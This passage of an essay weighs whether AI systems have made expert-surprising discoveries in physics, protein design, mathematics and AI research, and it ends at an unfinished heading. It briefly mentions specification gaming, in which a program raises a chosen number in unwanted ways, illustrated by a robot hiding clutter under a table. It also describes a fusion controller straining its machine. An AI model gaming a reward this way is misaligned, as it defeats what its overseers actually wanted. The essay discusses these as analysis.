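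To find the idea in a design, the researchers simplified it. They made each mirror either fully transparent or fully reflective, kept the change if it barely affected sensitivity, and then tuned what was left. In most of the designs they examined, two lasers fed the arms from the side, whereas LIGO splits a single beam at the corner. One design needed two 36-watt lasers, compared with Voyager's single 152-watt laser.

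Another design, for detecting exploding stars, contained mirrors weighing only 10 grams. The researchers suspected that light pushing on these mirrors was strengthening the signal, so they reran the simulation with infinitely heavy mirrors, which light can't move. The comparison showed that the push made the signal about 1,000 times stronger while adding little noise. Engineers could use that effect in detectors otherwise very different from Urania's.

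The simulation also had gaps. When it tested sensitivity at too few frequencies, Urania produced designs that worked at exactly those frequencies, so the researchers had to test 100. Their main comparison left out noise from heat in the mirror coatings. When they calculated this noise for the simplified designs, those with very short cavities had far too much, so they had to raise the minimum cavity length from 10 centimetres to 5 metres and repeat the tuning. They say that control of the mirrors and tolerance of imperfect parts still need investigation. Adhikari's reaction meets the condition about expert opinion, but until someone builds at least part of a design, the designs are only candidates for an AlphaZero moment.

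Newer work has made the search faster but still tests the designs in simulation. *Neural surrogates for designing gravitational wave detectors* (2025), also from Krenn's group, trains a neural network to imitate the slow simulator, then uses the simulator to check the designs the network rates highest. In *ADAPT for Science* (2026), Feng, Ni and colleagues had GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 improve the search procedure itself. On eight simulated layouts that were new to the system, its average error score was 0.204, compared with 0.452 for the best standard method.

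### Proteins from a general-purpose model

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape. Many drugs work by binding to one spot on a protein, so biologists want to design small proteins, called minibinders, that do the same. In November 2026, OpenAI announced in *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* that its language models could design proteins using reasoning and code. The company Onava made and tested the proteins.

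凤凰网's *OpenAI称GPT-6可独立设计蛋白质结构，实验成功率仍落后于专用模型* (2026) gives the laboratory results:

| Task | Tested | Bound to the target | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| New minibinders for five targets | 322 | 35 | 10.9% |
| New binding loops for six nanobodies (small antibodies) | 182 | 128 | 70% |
| Redesigned fragments of five antibody drugs | 272 | 179 | 66% |

The first task is the hardest, because the other two start from proteins already known to bind. GPT-6.2 proposed how a minibinder and its target, IL-7Rα, might fit together, then wrote code to explore suitable shapes and amino acids. But for the laboratory test, it supplied only the minibinders' three-dimensional shapes, and specialised models chose the amino acids and selected which designs to make. Researchers would have to put shapes from another source through the same later steps to find out how much GPT-6.2's shapes contributed.

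Success also varied a lot between targets. According to oaoage's *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計。結合を試した35件が狙いの標的に結合* (2026), IL-17A accounted for 18 of the 35 hits, VEGF-A for eight, PD-L1 for five, IL-7Rα for three and TrkA for one. An overall rate therefore depends heavily on which targets the researchers pick. RFdiffusion, a specialised tool from David Baker's laboratory, had a 19 per cent success rate in its original paper. That is nearly twice GPT-6.2's rate, but only a trial with the same targets and selection steps could show how much their success rates differ.

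The language models look stronger in tests done entirely by computer:

| Computer test | OpenAI's model | Specialised model |
|---|---|---|
| Building a protein around a fixed fragment | 43.7% (internal model) | 27.8% (RFdiffusion) |
| Designing a protein with a given overall fold | 18.9% | 17.1% (Proteina) |
| Fitting a small molecule to a protein | 93% (GPT-6.2) | 50% (DiffDock-L) |

The 43.7 per cent figure comes from an unreleased research model, and GPT-6.2 scored slightly below RFdiffusion at three-dimensional design. Models may also score well on some of the tests by remembering published structures. In an earlier account of its work with Retro Biosciences, OpenAI called computer-only tests of protein models "often of limited value", because a better score may not mean a more useful protein.

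GPT-6's proteins are surprising because a general language model could design them at all, which is better evidence of transfer than of a new strategy. They are not an AlphaZero moment, because nobody has identified a design principle in them that experts had rejected, and the minibinders bound less often than RFdiffusion's.

### A hypothesis that was partly in print

Language models have also proposed successful changes to laboratory methods. OpenAI reports that GPT-5, in a project with the start-up Red Queen Bio, introduced a "novel mechanism" that made a common DNA-copying method 79 times as efficient. Checking whether a mechanism is novel requires a literature search, which is harder to do well than measuring the improvement.

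Google's AI co-scientist shows the difficulty. *Unlocking Scientific Intuition & Reasoning at Digital Speed* (Kohli, 2026) describes it as a group of AI agents that read existing research and propose hypotheses, some of which laboratory experiments have confirmed. The best-known case, from early 2025, came from José Penadés's group at Imperial College London. The group studies stretches of bacterial DNA that travel between cells inside virus-like particles, and wanted to know how the same stretches had reached so many species.

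Their experiments had shown that the particles can attach to tails from different viruses, and the tail determines which bacteria a particle can enter. Before publishing this, Penadés gave the co-scientist the question. Two days later, its top-ranked hypothesis was the same explanation.

The co-scientist can't have copied the unpublished result. But New Scientist reported that the system had been given a 2023 paper in which the same group showed that these particles take their tails from viruses. The system still had to propose that the tails could come from viruses that infect other species. Penadés replied that all the pieces had been published separately and that the system had put them together. Both descriptions fit the facts, and they suggest a useful but fairly small step. The proposal can't count as an AlphaZero moment, because the experts already believed the answer.

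### AlphaFold: a great result without a surprising move

AlphaFold, from Google DeepMind, predicts a protein's folded shape from its amino acid sequence. Finding one shape in the laboratory can take years and cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. Kohli, who leads DeepMind's science programme, explains that the problem suited AI because it had a vast number of possible answers, a clear measure of accuracy and decades of measured structures to learn from. In the 2020 CASP competition, which compares predictions with laboratory measurements, AlphaFold 2 was nearly as accurate as experiments. DeepMind has since published predictions for more than 200 million proteins. Demis Hassabis and John Jumper shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry with Baker.

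AlphaFold clearly meets the test's condition of being better than known practice. It also did more than copy, since it learned from protein shapes that people had measured but predicts ones that nobody has. It fails the condition about expert opinion. Many biologists were surprised that a program could be so accurate so soon, but they had no reason to think the individual shapes were wrong. AlphaFold predicts what a protein looks like and doesn't propose an unexpected way of doing anything.

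The database is still valuable, because much useful science adds to what experts know without contradicting what they believe. More than three million researchers have used it, and most of them need a correct shape far more than a surprising one.

### What slow checking does

Burtsev, He and colleagues (2026), in *How AI is reshaping discovery in maths and physics*, point out that AI systems in experimental science have to wait while people mix chemicals, grow cells and deal with noisy data, whereas mathematical experiments are cheap and fast. With few experiments, a system can easily miss ideas that rarely work. If an odd kind of protein design worked once in 10,000 tries, 322 laboratory tests would have about a 3 per cent chance of including a success. AlphaZero played 44 million training games of chess, enough for something that rare to occur thousands of times.

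Researchers get round this by letting a simulator or a specialised model choose what to test. But a model trained on known proteins may give low scores to the designs that would surprise people. Krenn and colleagues say their approach needs a huge number of possibilities, a reliable and fairly fast simulator, and a well-defined goal. Optics has such simulators, which helps explain why the clearest surprises in laboratory science come from physics.

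A successful experiment gives more confidence than a simulation, but only about the conditions it covered. In February 2026, OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* reported that an automated laboratory had cut the cost of producing protein by 40 per cent. The Decoder notes that this result came from a single protein. When the researchers tried 12 others, they detected only six using a common method.

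An experiment can also make a bad idea look good if nobody measures the harm. DeepMind trained a program to control the hot gas in a Swiss fusion reactor, though some physicists had doubted that it would work at all. The program kept the gas stable for two seconds, partly by using magnetic coils meant for another purpose, a strategy that experts had been right to avoid. Martin Riedmiller, who led the research, recalls in the account by Dharna and colleagues that the physicists agreed the strategy was new, then asked the team never to use it again because it strained the machine.

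Most designs are never tested. DeepMind's GNoME program has predicted 380,000 new stable materials. A laboratory that made and tested one a day would need more than 1,000 years to finish, so any that would overturn what chemists believe may go untested for a long time.

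## AI research and other work with slow or unclear feedback

Early in 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel would have said that AI better than the best human experts was most of a decade away. By 13 November, when he published *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), he expected it by 2030 and thought it might come as early as 2027. An important reason was AI's rapid progress in mathematics. He expects similarly rapid progress in AI research, the work of designing and training better AI systems.

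### From mathematics to AI research

Patel starts from AI's skill at well-scoped problems with checkable answers. He accepts Toby Ord's point that there is very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or found new fields. But he thinks AI can go a long way without that ability, because it solved the Navier–Stokes problem without it.

Patel argues that AI research consists largely of well-scoped problems. Mathematicians want to understand why a statement is true, so a long list of settled conjectures is of limited use to them. AI companies mainly want a recipe that trains a better model for the same money, and they can measure whether they have found one. Patel says they have made progress for fifteen years without much new theory. A machine that worked through thousands of possible improvements would be enormously valuable to them, even if it never explained why the successful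 ones worked.

This kind of work also suits current models, which are very persistent and good at linking ideas from neighbouring fields. A better training method usually helps with many tasks at once, so a system that is good only at AI research could produce successors that are good at nearly everything.

Patel's example is the Transformer, the network design behind most language models, which researchers at Google published in 2017. Earlier language networks processed text one word at a time, which made training slow and made it hard to use information from words far back in the text. According to Patel, many researchers already knew before 2017 that attention, a mechanism that lets each word draw directly on any other, helps with both problems. The Transformer relied on attention and dropped the word-by-word processing. Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher whom Patel consulted, thinks people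 could have invented it two years earlier. If he is right, all the ingredients were available by 2015, and a program that had read the whole literature and could work nonstop might have combined them.

This is a reconstruction by people who know the answer, and Jacob Tsimerman's warning that proofs always look obvious once finished applies here too. The reconstruction also leaves out other combinations that looked just as promising in 2015 and would have failed. The example is better evidence that improvements spread to other tasks. Patel points out in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026) that researchers built the Transformer to translate text, and it turned out to be good at generating images too.

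### Whether AI research is easy to check

Cindy Wu, one of the critics Patel answers, objects that somebody has to define a measure of progress before a machine can improve on it. She thinks most of the work of building general AI is turning vague aims into measures that a system can't cheat. Patel replies that researchers already have good measures. The most basic is how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen. Others include how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game, and whether a model that had read only texts written before 1700 could work out general relativity.

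Predicting unseen text is a quick and reliable test, but a model can get better at it without giving more honest answers or better advice. Passing the relativity test would be much more impressive, but each attempt would take much longer because it would require training a new model on old texts. Patel's list therefore ranges from quick tests of narrow skills to slow tests of general ones.

Wu also says good measures depend on good data. Patel answers with a study he commissioned, which compared public training data and network designs from 2019 to 2026. It found that better data explained more of the progress than better designs did. Most of the data improvement came from filtering text and generating artificial text, which AI researchers can do without being experts in anything else. The study could not cover the private data that companies buy from specialists.

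Another objection is that experiments need chips. Lean can check a proof in minutes, while training a large model occupies thousands of chips for weeks. More ideas don't help a laboratory much if it lacks the chips to test them. One reply is that a researcher with better judgement runs fewer useless experiments, which has much the same effect as having more chips.

Laboratories try ideas on small models first because this takes less computing power, but small tests can mislead. Suppose one method cuts a small model's errors by 10 per cent and another cuts them by 5 per cent. If the first method's benefit halves with every tenfold increase in model size and the second's stays the same, then in a model 100 times larger the first cuts errors by only 2.5 per cent and the second still cuts them by 5 per cent. A program that chose the method that did best in the small test would choose the worse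 one for the large model. Researchers can test at several sizes and project the trend, but that takes more computing power and can still miss an idea that helps only very large models.

Choosing what to work on may be harder still. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, asked experienced AI safety researchers to compare research proposals and kept 92 pairs on which the researchers tended to agree. Claude Fable 5 chose the same proposal as the researchers 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing and an estimated 77 per cent for another human researcher. Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *IdeaTaste*, gave language models the literature up to 2025 and compared their proposals with what researchers published in 2026. Across more than 90,000 proposals, the models predicted broad directions well but specific methods much less well.

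Both tests score models on how well they agree with experts, so an AlphaZero moment would score badly. Strong Go players would have marked down a fifth-line shoulder hit, and a brilliant proposal that nobody thought of in 2026 wouldn't match any of that year's papers. Low scores show that models don't yet share researchers' judgement, but we can only find out whose judgement is better by running experiments.

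### TasteVal: experts and models with the same chips

Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) ran such experiments in *TasteVal*. They wrote eight new research tasks and kept them secret so that no model could have seen the answers. They also published a similar task that they didn't use. This task supplies about 5 billion tokens of raw web text in nine languages, from 1.47 billion in Chinese to 12 million in Zulu. The researcher must choose 500 million of them to train a small model that predicts good text equally well in all nine languages.

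To test judgement separately from programming, they split the work between two agents. The agent under test designed experiments and interpreted the results, and a second agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, wrote and ran the code. Each attempt could use one H100, a powerful AI chip, for up to 40 hours.

Twenty-four experts, some recently at OpenAI or Google DeepMind, worked under the same conditions and with the same coding agent. They were paid to spend 4 to 16 hours reading about the field beforehand, and they could not use AI to design experiments. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt set the standard.

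The main measure compares the chip time a model and an expert need to reach the expert's score. A model that takes 20 hours to match what an expert achieved in 40 is twice as efficient. Claude Opus 5.5, the best of 20 models, was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert.

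Jaffe and Sherburn estimate that this efficiency has doubled every three months since December 2025, after doubling every 14 months before that. Recent models therefore reach a good result much sooner, but the quality of their final results after 40 hours has kept doubling about every 14.6 months, with no clear acceleration.

The tasks are also easier to check than most frontier research, because the model sees a score for each attempt. When the researchers hid the scoring method and the scores on four of the tasks, Opus 5.0's efficiency fell from 1.12 times the experts' to 0.54 times. The comparison is biased against the model because the experts had seen their scores, and with only four tasks the drop could be due to chance. If the drop is real, removing the score reduces a model's efficiency by about half but doesn't make it useless. Opus 5.0 built its own tests, often from public data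 chosen as a likely match for the hidden data.

The best experts were still better at telling a real improvement from luck. Early on, they measured how much the results varied between identical runs, and they later ignored any gain smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random starting point. A researcher who rarely repeats experiments will sometimes mistake noise for a discovery, especially when the result is surprising.

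### How much AI speeds up research at Anthropic

METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI, studied whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. METR staff spent 11 weeks there, interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers.

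Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports a central estimate that Anthropic's version of an index combining many benchmark scores has risen since October 2025 at 1.9 times its earlier rate. The 95 per cent confidence interval is 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of doing the analysis give figures from 1.1, which would be hard to distinguish from no speed-up, to 2.9. Including other companies' models gives 1.4.

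METR is confident that faster growth in computing power doesn't explain the change. It attributes perhaps 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI assistance, which would mean that without AI, Anthropic would be improving its models at roughly 1.2 times the old rate. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. But much of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers, which are the easiest to improve on and to measure. Based on METR's own tests of public models, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) concludes that the skills needed for AI research are also becoming harder to measure.

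Faster coding does not necessarily make research much faster. If coding takes half of a researcher's time and AI makes it eight times as fast, the whole job still takes 56 per cent as long as before, so the researcher is 1.8 times as productive. The gain is smaller if the work then has to wait for chips.

Patel adds that the heaviest tenth of users among OpenAI's researchers went from using about $1,000 of internal coding agents a day at the start of summer to more than $7,000 by the end of August. Patel also cites Anthropic's statement that Claude led more than 26 per cent of its AI research work in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. These figures show that researchers find AI worth using, but spending doesn't measure what they discover.

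### Faster work without a surprising idea

A company could double its pace using only familiar ideas, so METR's estimate can't tell us whether AI has had an AlphaZero moment in AI research. TasteVal comes closer, because Jaffe and Sherburn had Claude Fable 5.0 search the literature and judge how new each idea was. It classified 540 final submissions from 18 models, as well as all the experts' submissions:

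| Class | Meaning | Experts | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned | Follows a known recipe | 20% | Most submissions from the less efficient attempts |
| Composed | Combines known parts in a new way | 72% | Most submissions from the more efficient attempts |
| Modified | Changes the structure of a known part | 8% | Rare before GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Invented | Contains a part not found in the literature | 0% | 0% |

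The researchers also checked about 1,600 experiments from the most efficient attempts, including failures, and found no inventions there either.

The experts didn't invent anything, so the result doesn't show that they are more original than the models. Forty hours on one chip may be too little for a new idea to produce results, while tuning and combining known methods can get a good score. An AlphaZero moment also doesn't require an invention in this sense. On Douglas's account, the Transformer might count as Composed or Modified, and most of the tools in the unit distance disproof already existed.

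None of the published evidence from TasteVal or METR includes a research idea that an AI proposed and specialists rejected, but that then worked. Such an idea may exist inside a company. Anthropic withheld so much of METR's evidence that outsiders couldn't rule it out, and a company that had found a better way to train models would have good reason to keep it secret. For now, the public evidence supports the claim that AI speeds up research and is getting better at combining known methods, but it doesn't show that AI has produced a Move 37 in research.

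### Business, politics and war

These fields have no well-known case of an AI strategy that experts thought was wrong but that then beat expert practice. The nearest examples come from games such as Diplomacy, where programs found unusual plans, but the rules were fixed and every game had a score. The lack of a well-known case is only weak evidence that none exists, because a trading firm or an army would try to hide a winning strategy, and outsiders would struggle to tell a good strategy from luck.

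Work of this kind often has no clear score. A company can raise this year's profit by cutting research that it will need in five years, and a general can win a battle in a way that makes the war harder to end. People can choose a number to maximise, but a program may then raise it in a way nobody wanted, like the household robot that hides clutter under the table.

Repetition is also slow and expensive. Suppose a new campaign strategy would win 55 per cent of close elections instead of 50. A party would need about 800 elections to have a good chance of detecting the difference, which would take 3,200 years at one national election every four years. AlphaZero generated 800 training games of chess in under a second.

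In the Dwarkesh Podcast's June 2026 conversation *Grant Sanderson*, Dwarkesh Patel argued that people pay too much attention to whether a task can be checked and too little to whether a machine can practise it. A developer can easily check whether a program has bought the right item from an online shop, but the shop will block a program that tries the same checkout a thousand times. With code, a developer can copy a project hundreds of times and let an AI attempt the same change in each copy. Because every attempt starts from the same point, any difference between success and failure must come from what the AI did. Someone who starts a business or trades shares for a day can't return to the same starting point and try again.

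Finally, the rules change as people react. Investors copy a profitable trade until it stops being profitable, voters tire of a message, and an enemy adapts. A military planner can run millions of simulated battles, but the simulation relies on assumptions about how the enemy will behave, and a program may find a plan that works in the simulation only because those assumptions are wrong. Urania similarly designed detectors that worked only at the frequencies the simulator tested.

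Some of this work gives quick feedback. A company can show two versions of an advertisement to thousands of people and compare sales the same day. If surprising strategies come from search and a good way to score results, we should expect them in advertising well before diplomacy.

A reader who uses AI at work every day told Patel that he saw nothing like the progress described in the essay. Patel agreed that current systems are worse than people at almost everything. His forecast relies on AI research being an exception, and on that research then producing systems that can do the other work.

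### When a good idea takes a century to show its worth

Even in mathematics, some ideas can't be tested quickly. In the June conversation, Patel suggested that it could take a hundred years to find out whether a concept was useful. Grant Sanderson, who makes the 3Blue1Brown mathematics videos, developed the point through the history of group theory, the study of symmetry.

By the eighteenth century, mathematicians had formulas for solving equations up to the fourth degree, such as x⁴ + 2x = 5, but none for the fifth. Joseph-Louis Lagrange noticed that the known formulas depended on symmetry. For instance, the expression (a + b)(c + d) takes only three different values when its four letters are rearranged, which makes it possible to reduce a fourth-degree equation to a third-degree one. The same method fails for the fifth degree because it needs an expression in five letters that takes three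 or four values, and none exists.

About 50 years later, Niels Henrik Abel proved that no general formula exists for fifth-degree equations. Évariste Galois then studied the symmetries in more depth. The famous problem was already solved and his papers were hard to follow, and the mathematicians who received them turned them down. After he died in a duel, about 20 years passed before Joseph Liouville saw the value of his notes, and another 20 or so before Camille Jordan turned them into something like modern group theory. In the twentieth century, the physicist Murray Gell-Mann used group theory to predict quarks.

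A verifier that checked only whether someone had solved the problem would have given Abel full credit and Galois none. Human judges at the time did little better. Sanderson suggests that a machine might be rewarded for finding small concepts that explain a lot, though he doesn't think this would be easy to measure.

Feedback can be slow in AI research too, and Patel's argument has to allow for this. Neural networks were out of favour for long periods before fast chips and large datasets made them work well. A program that tested them fairly on the computers of 1990 might have dropped them. Quick tests are good at finding what works with today's equipment, but they can reject ideas that need faster chips or more data than are available.

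### Forecasts that depend on AI research

Patel thinks AI will match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years. He expects it to compress so much progress into a single year that AI will match the best experts in every field by 2030.

In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), a podcast episode released on 27 November, two guests estimated the chance that AI would become more capable than any human expert before 2029. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, put it above 50 per cent. He thinks companies are slightly more likely than not to fully automate AI research in 2027, unless they slow down substantially. Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, put the chance at about 20 per cent, and his median date for full automation is 2040.

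Kokotajlo and Erdil disagree mainly about what happens when AI improves but the number of chips stays the same. Kokotajlo expects each improvement to speed up the next, probably by a lot. Erdil accepts that such a loop is possible but thinks the evidence is too weak to expect it to continue long enough to produce, say, ten years of progress in six months.

Jaffe and Sherburn put TasteVal's growth rate into the AI Futures Project's forecasting model, in place of the slower rate that Kokotajlo had assumed in August. In the model, the chance that better choice of experiments alone would make AI progress self-reinforcing rose from 51 to 88 per cent. The median date for superhuman AI moved from mid-2030 to late 2028, and the chance of reaching it before 2030 rose from 46 to 69 per cent.

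They call these results naive extrapolations. The calculation assumes that AI gets better at choosing problems as fast as it gets better at designing experiments, and that judgement learned on one chip carries over to research on thousands. They also warn that growth so far has come from tuning and adapting known methods, and may slow if further progress needs new ideas.

In a second model, by a group of economists, progress can sustain itself across most of the plausible range if AI does all the research. If people still receive a third of research spending, progress can sustain itself only in the upper half of that range, and it cannot do so at all once experiments take more than about 30 per cent of the budget.

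Erdil also made two predictions for 2027 that are much easier to check. He expects AI that can beat any video game on Steam, the largest online game shop, and AI that can control a robot to fold laundry at roughly human speed.

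## What the cases show about general and narrow capability

How much we can infer from an AI's success in mathematics about its ability to fold laundry or run a company depends on what kind of ability the success required. The table compares nine cases on points relevant to this question.

| Case | System | Verifier | Cost of a trial | Source of the ideas | Transfer to other tasks | Adoption by people |
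|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go (AlphaGo, AlphaGo Zero) | Built for Go | Rules of the game | Very low | Human games and self-play, later self-play alone | The method moved to chess and shogi, but the trained network didn't | Professionals play its corner sequences |
| Chess (AlphaZero) | One method, a separate network for each game | Rules of the game | Very low | Self-play | As for Go | Carlsen used its ideas |
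| Poker (Libratus) | Built for poker | Rules of the game | Very low | Self-play | The approach extended to six players | Overbets became common |
| 4×4 matrices (AlphaEvolve) | Language models inside a search program | Exact arithmetic | Low | Changes to code, kept if they scored well | Dozens of problems, each with its own scoring program | Others simplified the scheme |
| Unit distances | General language model | Expert readers | Low to write, slow to check | Known tools from number theory | Such models solve problems in many fields | Mathematicians shortened and improved the proof |
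| Matrix exponent of 9/4 | General language model | Lean, for the lower bound | A few hours of computing for a typical October result | Known theory and new steps | As for unit distances | Explicit algorithms within a month |
| Riemann hypothesis | General language model, guided by a mathematician | Lean | Months of work, minutes to check | Existing number theory and a new use of theta lifts | Nobody has yet used the method on a different problem | Shorter proofs and guides |
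| Entangled photons (PyTheus) | Built for optics | Simulation, then a laboratory | Low in simulation, high in the laboratory | Rules of optics | Other optics experiments | Physicists use the principle |
| AI research (TasteVal) | General language model | Score on a hidden test | Up to 40 hours on one chip | Known methods, adapted and combined | Eight tasks, all in AI research | No rejected idea to adopt |

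In almost every case in the table, there was a reliable way to check results and it was easy to run many trials. PyTheus needed a laboratory only at the end, and experts could read the unit distance proof in far less time than they would have needed to find it. Between 2016 and 2026, the checks changed much less than the systems did. DeepMind built AlphaGo for one game, while the models behind the recent proofs also write code and answer questions about everyday topics such as cooking.

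Conjectures about number sequences allow a direct comparison of the two kinds of system. In *OEIS Open*, Adamczewski (2026) gave general language models 492 open conjectures about sequences of whole numbers, with Lean and a few simple tools. Claude Opus 4.8 settled 147 of them, or 30 per cent, with a limit of $50 per conjecture. DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus, which adds AlphaProof and an elaborate evolutionary search to a language model, had settled 44 at a similar cost per success. Opus 4.8 was about three months newer than the language model inside Nexus, so better models probably explain part of the gap.

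Special machinery still helps when the language model stays the same. On one test in *Formal Conjectures* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 22 per cent of the problems, AlphaProof 49 per cent, and a version of Nexus that combined them 66 per cent. But *Eureka* (2026) notes that a basic loop, in which a model writes Lean and revises it after each error, also solved all nine Erdős problems that Nexus had solved, though it cost more on the hardest ones.

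*Eureka* also gives evidence of transfer. Its free proof service uses DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a general model with no special training for the work. The service proved 670 of 672 problems from the Putnam, a hard American university competition, and 850 of 866 statements about computer programs. No single AlphaZero network could do anything comparable. However, both kinds of task are written in Lean, so this transfer was between two subjects that share a verifier.

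### The inference in three steps

An essay in Boston Review describes an argument that had been circulating among mathematicians. According to the argument, people said AI would never solve Go, but AlphaZero solved it, and since Go and mathematics are both games, AI will solve mathematics too. The essay rewrites this in logical symbols to show that it never states that what is true of one game is true of every other. AI has since solved some of the most famous problems in mathematics, but the argument is still flawed, because the same reasoning would show that AI will solve football.

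A more careful version has three steps:

1. A system found something that experts had rejected.
2. Finding it required some ability, beyond making a great many attempts.
3. That ability carries over to other tasks.

The first step holds for the fifth-line shoulder hit, Libratus's overbets, the unit distance disproof and PyTheus's design. It fails for AlphaFold and for the Riemann hypothesis, which nearly everyone believed. This barely weakens the larger inference, because proving what everyone believes can take as much ability as refuting it. Expert rejection is useful mainly as evidence that the system didn't pick up a popular opinion.

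The second step is harder to establish in games, because the method involves millions of attempts. AlphaGo Zero's network had clearly learned a lot about Go, since it played reasonably well without search. KataGo's trouble with rings of stones shows that this learning can be narrower than a program's results suggest. The unit distance disproof is better evidence, because the model had no quick score to guide it.

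The third step fails for an AlphaZero network but largely succeeds for language models within mathematics. The evidence outside mathematics is thinner, though GPT-6.2 could contribute to protein design. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, Wiblin (2026) lists a mathematical breakthrough by OpenAI and AI's continuing struggle to run a business among the year's main evidence.

Another theorem proved by AI does little to settle the third step, because it is likely whether AI has general ability or is good only at tasks with a reliable score. To use invented figures, suppose the chance of a surprising success on a task with such a score is 90 per cent if AI has general ability and 75 per cent if it doesn't. A success would then multiply the odds in favour of general ability by 90/75, or 1.2. On a task without a reliable score, the chances might be 40 and 5 per cent, and a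 success would multiply the odds by eight. We cannot multiply by 1.2 again for every new theorem, because once a model has proved several, we would expect it to prove more under either reading.

In *Solving maths won't solve intelligence*, Kucharski argues that many important questions have no provable answer. His example is the Prussian legal code of 1794, which was meant to cover every case. It had more than 17,000 articles and still left judges to interpret undefined terms and situations nobody had foreseen. The example shows that formal rules can't settle what is fair, but not that a system good at mathematics must be bad at such questions, since the drafters didn't struggle for lack of mathematical skill.

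### Yudkowsky and Hanson on AlphaGo Zero

Eliezer Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated in 2008 whether one AI project could improve so quickly that it overtook the rest of the world, an event they called "foom". Hanson thought powerful AI would need a lot of accumulated knowledge and many specialised parts, which a whole economy of companies would supply. Yudkowsky expected a better basic design to matter much more.

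In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, Yudkowsky (2017) counted the program as evidence for his side of that debate. It had become stronger without the centuries of human Go knowledge. One laboratory had built it from a simple design, without buying components from a market of suppliers. In about two years, Go programs had also gone from never seriously challenging a professional to playing far better than all of them, without any self-improving AI. Yudkowsky accepted that AlphaGo was not a general AI and that Go is a closed system suited to self-play. But he argued that if progress had to be slow and specific to each field, Go programs should not have improved in this way.

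Hanson replied that computer science already had many simple tools that beat people at particular jobs, such as sorting lists or fitting a line to data, and that AlphaGo Zero was an impressive addition. He argued that most real problems still require complicated combinations of tools, whose details matter more than their basic design. The best evidence would be the complexity of the strongest broad systems, and a program that plays one game couldn't provide that evidence. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he says that large, sudden innovations that greatly improved a system's performance could change his view.

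Broad systems now exist, and they support parts of both arguments. One kind of network, the Transformer, underlies models that write proofs, software and protein designs, which is much closer to what Yudkowsky expected. Hanson's 2017 estimate that human-level AI might take centuries at past rates of progress looks far too long. But unlike AlphaGo Zero, the new systems were first trained on as much human knowledge as their developers could collect, and the unit distance disproof depended on that knowledge. No company is far ahead of the others either, since Anthropic and OpenAI released proofs of VP ≠ VNP on the same day.

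Yudkowsky has since written that deep learning spread to new tasks faster and earlier than even he had argued in the debate. Aaronson (2026) writes in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* that Yudkowsky was right about the greatest challenge of our lifetimes and that he himself was wrong. This is a judgement about how much AI matters, and it doesn't address whether one system can outpace everyone else.

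### Built-in knowledge, skill and experience

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, questioned how much AlphaZero had learned from nothing. In *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence* (2018), he pointed out that its designers had built in the tree search. If the designers supplied part of the intelligence, they may have to supply different parts for the next task. MuZero later learned its own model of the game but kept the tree search. Language models weaken Marcus's argument more, because OpenAI's model disproved the unit distance conjecture without any special system for searching through proofs. Marcus, however, argued in 2025 that language models which write and run code had become the kind of hybrid he had long recommended. The results in *Formal Conjectures*, where the combined system beat both of its parts, give this some support.

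François Chollet, an AI researcher, objected to using skill as a measure of intelligence. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given the knowledge it started with and how much practice it had. If one program reaches a certain level at a new game after playing it 100 times and another needs 10 million, they have the same skill, but the first is far more intelligent in Chollet's sense. AlphaZero does badly by this standard. A person playing ten games of chess a day would need about 12,000 years to play the 44 million games in its training.

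Chollet designed a set of visual puzzles called ARC, in which a system must work out each new rule from a few examples. OpenAI's o3 model scored over 75 per cent on the first version in December 2024. Chollet called this an important advance in adapting to new tasks, though he did not consider o3 a general intelligence. AI's recent results in mathematics look better than AlphaZero's by his standard, because a language model can solve a problem it has never practised. But the model has also read more than anyone could in thousands of lifetimes, and his definition counts that reading as experience. It is therefore still unclear how intelligent these models are by his measure, even though they are now extremely skilled.

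David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project, and Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, argued in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) that AI was running out of useful human data. They said imitation can't produce discoveries no person has made, so future systems should learn mainly by acting in the world and observing the results. Their main example was AlphaProof, which started from about 100,000 human proofs and generated 100 million more by working with a proof checker.

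The results of 2026 only partly support them. Developers do train today's models by trial and error, but in experiments with small models, this mostly made them more reliable at things they could already sometimes do. The models that disproved conjectures also drew heavily on human writing, and general models did better than AlphaProof's successor on the number sequences. Sutton called language models a dead end in 2025, largely because they don't keep learning from experience. That criticism applies more to long jobs in a changing world than to single proofs, so the theorems don't refute it. Silver left DeepMind in early 2026 to start Ineffable Intelligence, a company that pursues learning from experience.

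### Counting the failures

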